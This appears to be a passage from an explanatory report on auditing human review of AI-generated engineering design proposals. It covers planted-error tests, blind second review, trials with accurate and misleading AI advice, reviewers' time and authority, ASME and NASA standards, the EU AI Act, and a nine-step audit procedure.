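*Planted errors* measure detection more directly. Somebody puts known faults into a few proposals, mixes them with sound ones, and records what the reviewers do. The most useful faults, such as a clamped joint that should rotate, give plausible results. A colleague has to keep a list of the faults and remove them all before anything goes to manufacture. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent. A small test can reveal a serious weakness but can't show that the review is safe.

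In a *blind second review*, another engineer judges the same case without seeing the first engineer's decision. The second engineer should work from the load specification, because an error in the prepared input file would mislead both of them. Disagreement does not prove that the first engineer was wrong. Li and colleagues had two people review 262 papers, most of which the model had been unsure about. The two reviewers agreed on both the topic label and whether to keep the paper in 180 cases, or 69 percent. A third person reassessed the other 82.

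### Trials with strong and weak AI

An average success rate can hide what happens when the AI is badly wrong. Joint Activity Testing addresses this by measuring how well people perform with AI advice at different levels of quality. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods are among its developers, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*.

The developers describe one of their tests in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). For the test, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Each case came with no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes on the relevant vital signs, or both the prediction and the notes.

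Participants separated emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Suppose that without AI they rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A 100 percent loss would close this 3-point gap, and a 120 percent loss would make them slightly more concerned about the patients who are not in danger.

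Participants failed to correct the AI's misleading predictions on some cases that they found easy without the AI. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

To see how an average can hide this, suppose that 90 percent of predictions are of the best kind and 10 percent of the worst. Taking the midpoints of the two ranges, the average change is

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 ≈ +43 percent.

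A company that looked only at this figure would adopt the system, even though in one case in ten its staff could no longer tell an emergency from a routine case.

The published ranges describe the extremes, and nearly all the participants were students. The developers report that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, and they acknowledge that the method is slow and expensive. In an equivalent test for a design workflow, engineers would review some brackets with the right loads, some with a small error and some with a major load missing, and the results would be reported separately for each group. Nobody appears to have published such a test with practising engineers.

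### Can the reviewer disagree?

A reviewer may miss a planted error because of poor judgement or because the job is impossible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (they can't be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly.

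The easiest thing to check is whether reviewers have enough time. Faas and colleagues held workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. MechFoundry would create the same time pressure. It finished 50 analyses in under five and a half hours, but an engineer who needs 20 minutes to check each one would take almost 17 hours.

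To check whether reviewers have authority, an auditor can look at what happened after a reviewer stopped a design. If a manager always released the design anyway, the reviewer had no real power. The workflow favours approval if overriding the AI's proposal takes a meeting and approving it takes one click.

The auditor should also look at what was on the reviewer's screen. MechFoundry instructs the AI to propose only the supports and loads that the user's description mentions. A reviewer who sees only the description and the proposal will find that they match, even if both leave out a load in the specification.

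Good presentation can make reviewers less likely to check AI drafts carefully. In Klatt and colleagues' study, documents drafted with AI scored higher and varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points compared with 19.2 without AI. Eleven of the 13 practitioners interviewed still rejected AI output that no human had reviewed, and one warned that polished drafts might lead people to skip the review. Poor organisation used to give readers a reason to look more closely at a draft, and they lose that cue when every draft is tidy.

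### When corrections reveal a faulty procedure

In Li and colleagues' project, the language model extracted facts from each paper, and the researchers could endorse, modify or reject each part of the result. They made 959 decisions and chose to modify or reject in 627 (65 percent).

That figure is not the model's error rate, because some of the faults were in the researchers' instructions. For example, they wanted to know how much a given amount of released heat warms a city, but a reviewer noticed that the model had extracted values from papers that described the warming effect of urbanisation in general, without isolating the effect of released heat. The researchers had not defined clearly enough which values counted, so they added stricter criteria to the prompt and ran the extraction again. Another review showed that their form did not distinguish papers that estimated the heat themselves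 from papers that took the figure from elsewhere, so they added a field for it.

If reviewers only correct each entry by hand, the model can repeat the same mistakes in the next batch. For example, if engineers at a design firm keep changing clamped joints to joints that rotate, the firm should change the instructions that produce the clamped joints. It should also recheck the brackets it approved under the old instructions, since some reviewers will have missed the same fault.

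The project's most serious unnoticed error came from a person who miscalculated a summary statistic. Nobody caught it for months, but the researchers could trace and correct it because they had kept every intermediate version. An audit that checks only the AI's contributions would miss errors like this one.

The project involved one team and one topic, and no comparison group worked without the reviews. The reviewers' understanding also changed during the project, so some later modifications may reflect new criteria rather than worse output. A firm that revises its instructions should therefore report correction rates separately for each version.

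### Standards and law

Engineering standards distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, from *validation*, which is checking how well the model represents reality for its intended use. MechFoundry's comparison with conventional finite elements is verification. Loading a real park bench and measuring how far it bends would be validation.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) covers both questions for stress analysis in V&V 10, which it revised in 2019. Its 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, calls for more evidence when a decision depends more on the model or when a wrong decision could do more harm. The same rule makes sense for audits, so an audit should use more planted errors for a bracket that lifts a jet engine than for one that holds a cable.

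NASA issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008 and revision B in 2024. The standard lists factors for rating a simulation's credibility, including verification, validation, input quality and the uncertainty of the results.

These standards cover design work. NASA's applies to its own programmes and to contractors whose contracts call for it, while ASME's are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. Both organisations' standards can be used to assess the simulation, but they don't specify what share of errors the person at an approval gate must catch.

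Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most design workflows fall outside these rules. Annex III lists uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary product design. A system can also be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment. The duties for such systems start in August 2028. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* gives the example of hospital software that warns of a patient's decline, which the Act is expected to treat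 as high-risk because it is a certified medical device. A program that helps design a bracket would normally be exempt because it is not part of the bracket. Software that designs an implant for a particular patient might not be exempt, because it may itself count as a medical device.

AI Frontiers' article criticises Article 14 for requiring human oversight without examining how AI affects human decisions. This is slightly unfair, since Article 14 mentions automation bias. But a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still miss a wrong load, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often that happens.

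### Paperwork and defensive overrides

The software should record everything it can automatically, because manual forms take time and may go unread. If each gate needed a two-minute form, MechFoundry's 50 objects would require ten hours of form-filling, almost twice as long as the analyses themselves. Reviewers need to write a reason only for proposals they change and for a small random sample of those they accept. The firm can drop any field that no investigation has used.

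If an audit counts only missed faults, people who know they are being tested will reject more proposals to protect themselves. Suppose a test contains 20 planted faults and 80 sound proposals. One engineer catches 14 faults and changes 4 sound proposals. Another catches all 20 faults but also rejects 70 sound proposals, and still ranks higher on detection rate alone.

The audit should count both kinds of error and use the break-even formula. The first engineer catches 70 percent of faults and needlessly changes 5 percent of sound proposals, a ratio of 14. The second has a ratio of 1.1. If 90 percent of the program's real proposals are good and both errors cost the same, review pays only above a ratio of 9, so the first engineer's review is worthwhile and the second's is harmful. (This assumes that every fault caught is also repaired, which the audit has to check separately.)

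Scoring both errors won't completely remove the problem. Reviewers may still fear a failed bracket more than a wasted week, and they may learn to recognise planted faults. A firm can reduce the pressure by using the results to improve the workflow before it uses them to judge individuals. If needless changes rise after the audit begins, the audit is doing harm and the firm should change it.

### A short audit procedure

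Some of these steps have evidence behind them, though little of it comes from design. The others are judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List every point where a person or an AI can change the design, including after the solver has run. | Judgement |
| 2. Compare the approved loads, supports and materials with the original specification. | Evidence from design: the wrong loads in Gmeiner and colleagues' experiment |
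| 3. Record proposals, versions, changes and reasons, and save the original before anyone goes back to an earlier gate. | Some evidence: Li and colleagues used such records to trace an error. The choice of fields is judgement |
| 4. Simulate the original and corrected designs under the same verified loads, in a model that did not choose the proposal. | Evidence: mathematical results on selection bias |
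| 5. Check a random sample of accepted proposals, with more from the riskier groups. | Evidence from the climate-literature project. The choice of groups is judgement |
| 6. Plant faults among sound proposals, and count missed faults and needless changes. | Judgement, supported by experiments that gave people deliberately wrong advice |
| 7. Test reviewers with good, mediocre and misleading proposals, and report each group separately. | Evidence from nursing |
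| 8. Check that reviewers have the time, authority and information to disagree. | Mostly judgement, with some support from theory and small workshops |
| 9. When the same correction keeps recurring, fix the procedure and recheck earlier approvals. | Evidence from one project without a comparison group. Rechecking approvals is judgement |

A small firm could start with step 2, which needs no statistics or special software. One engineer with the specification can do it in an afternoon.
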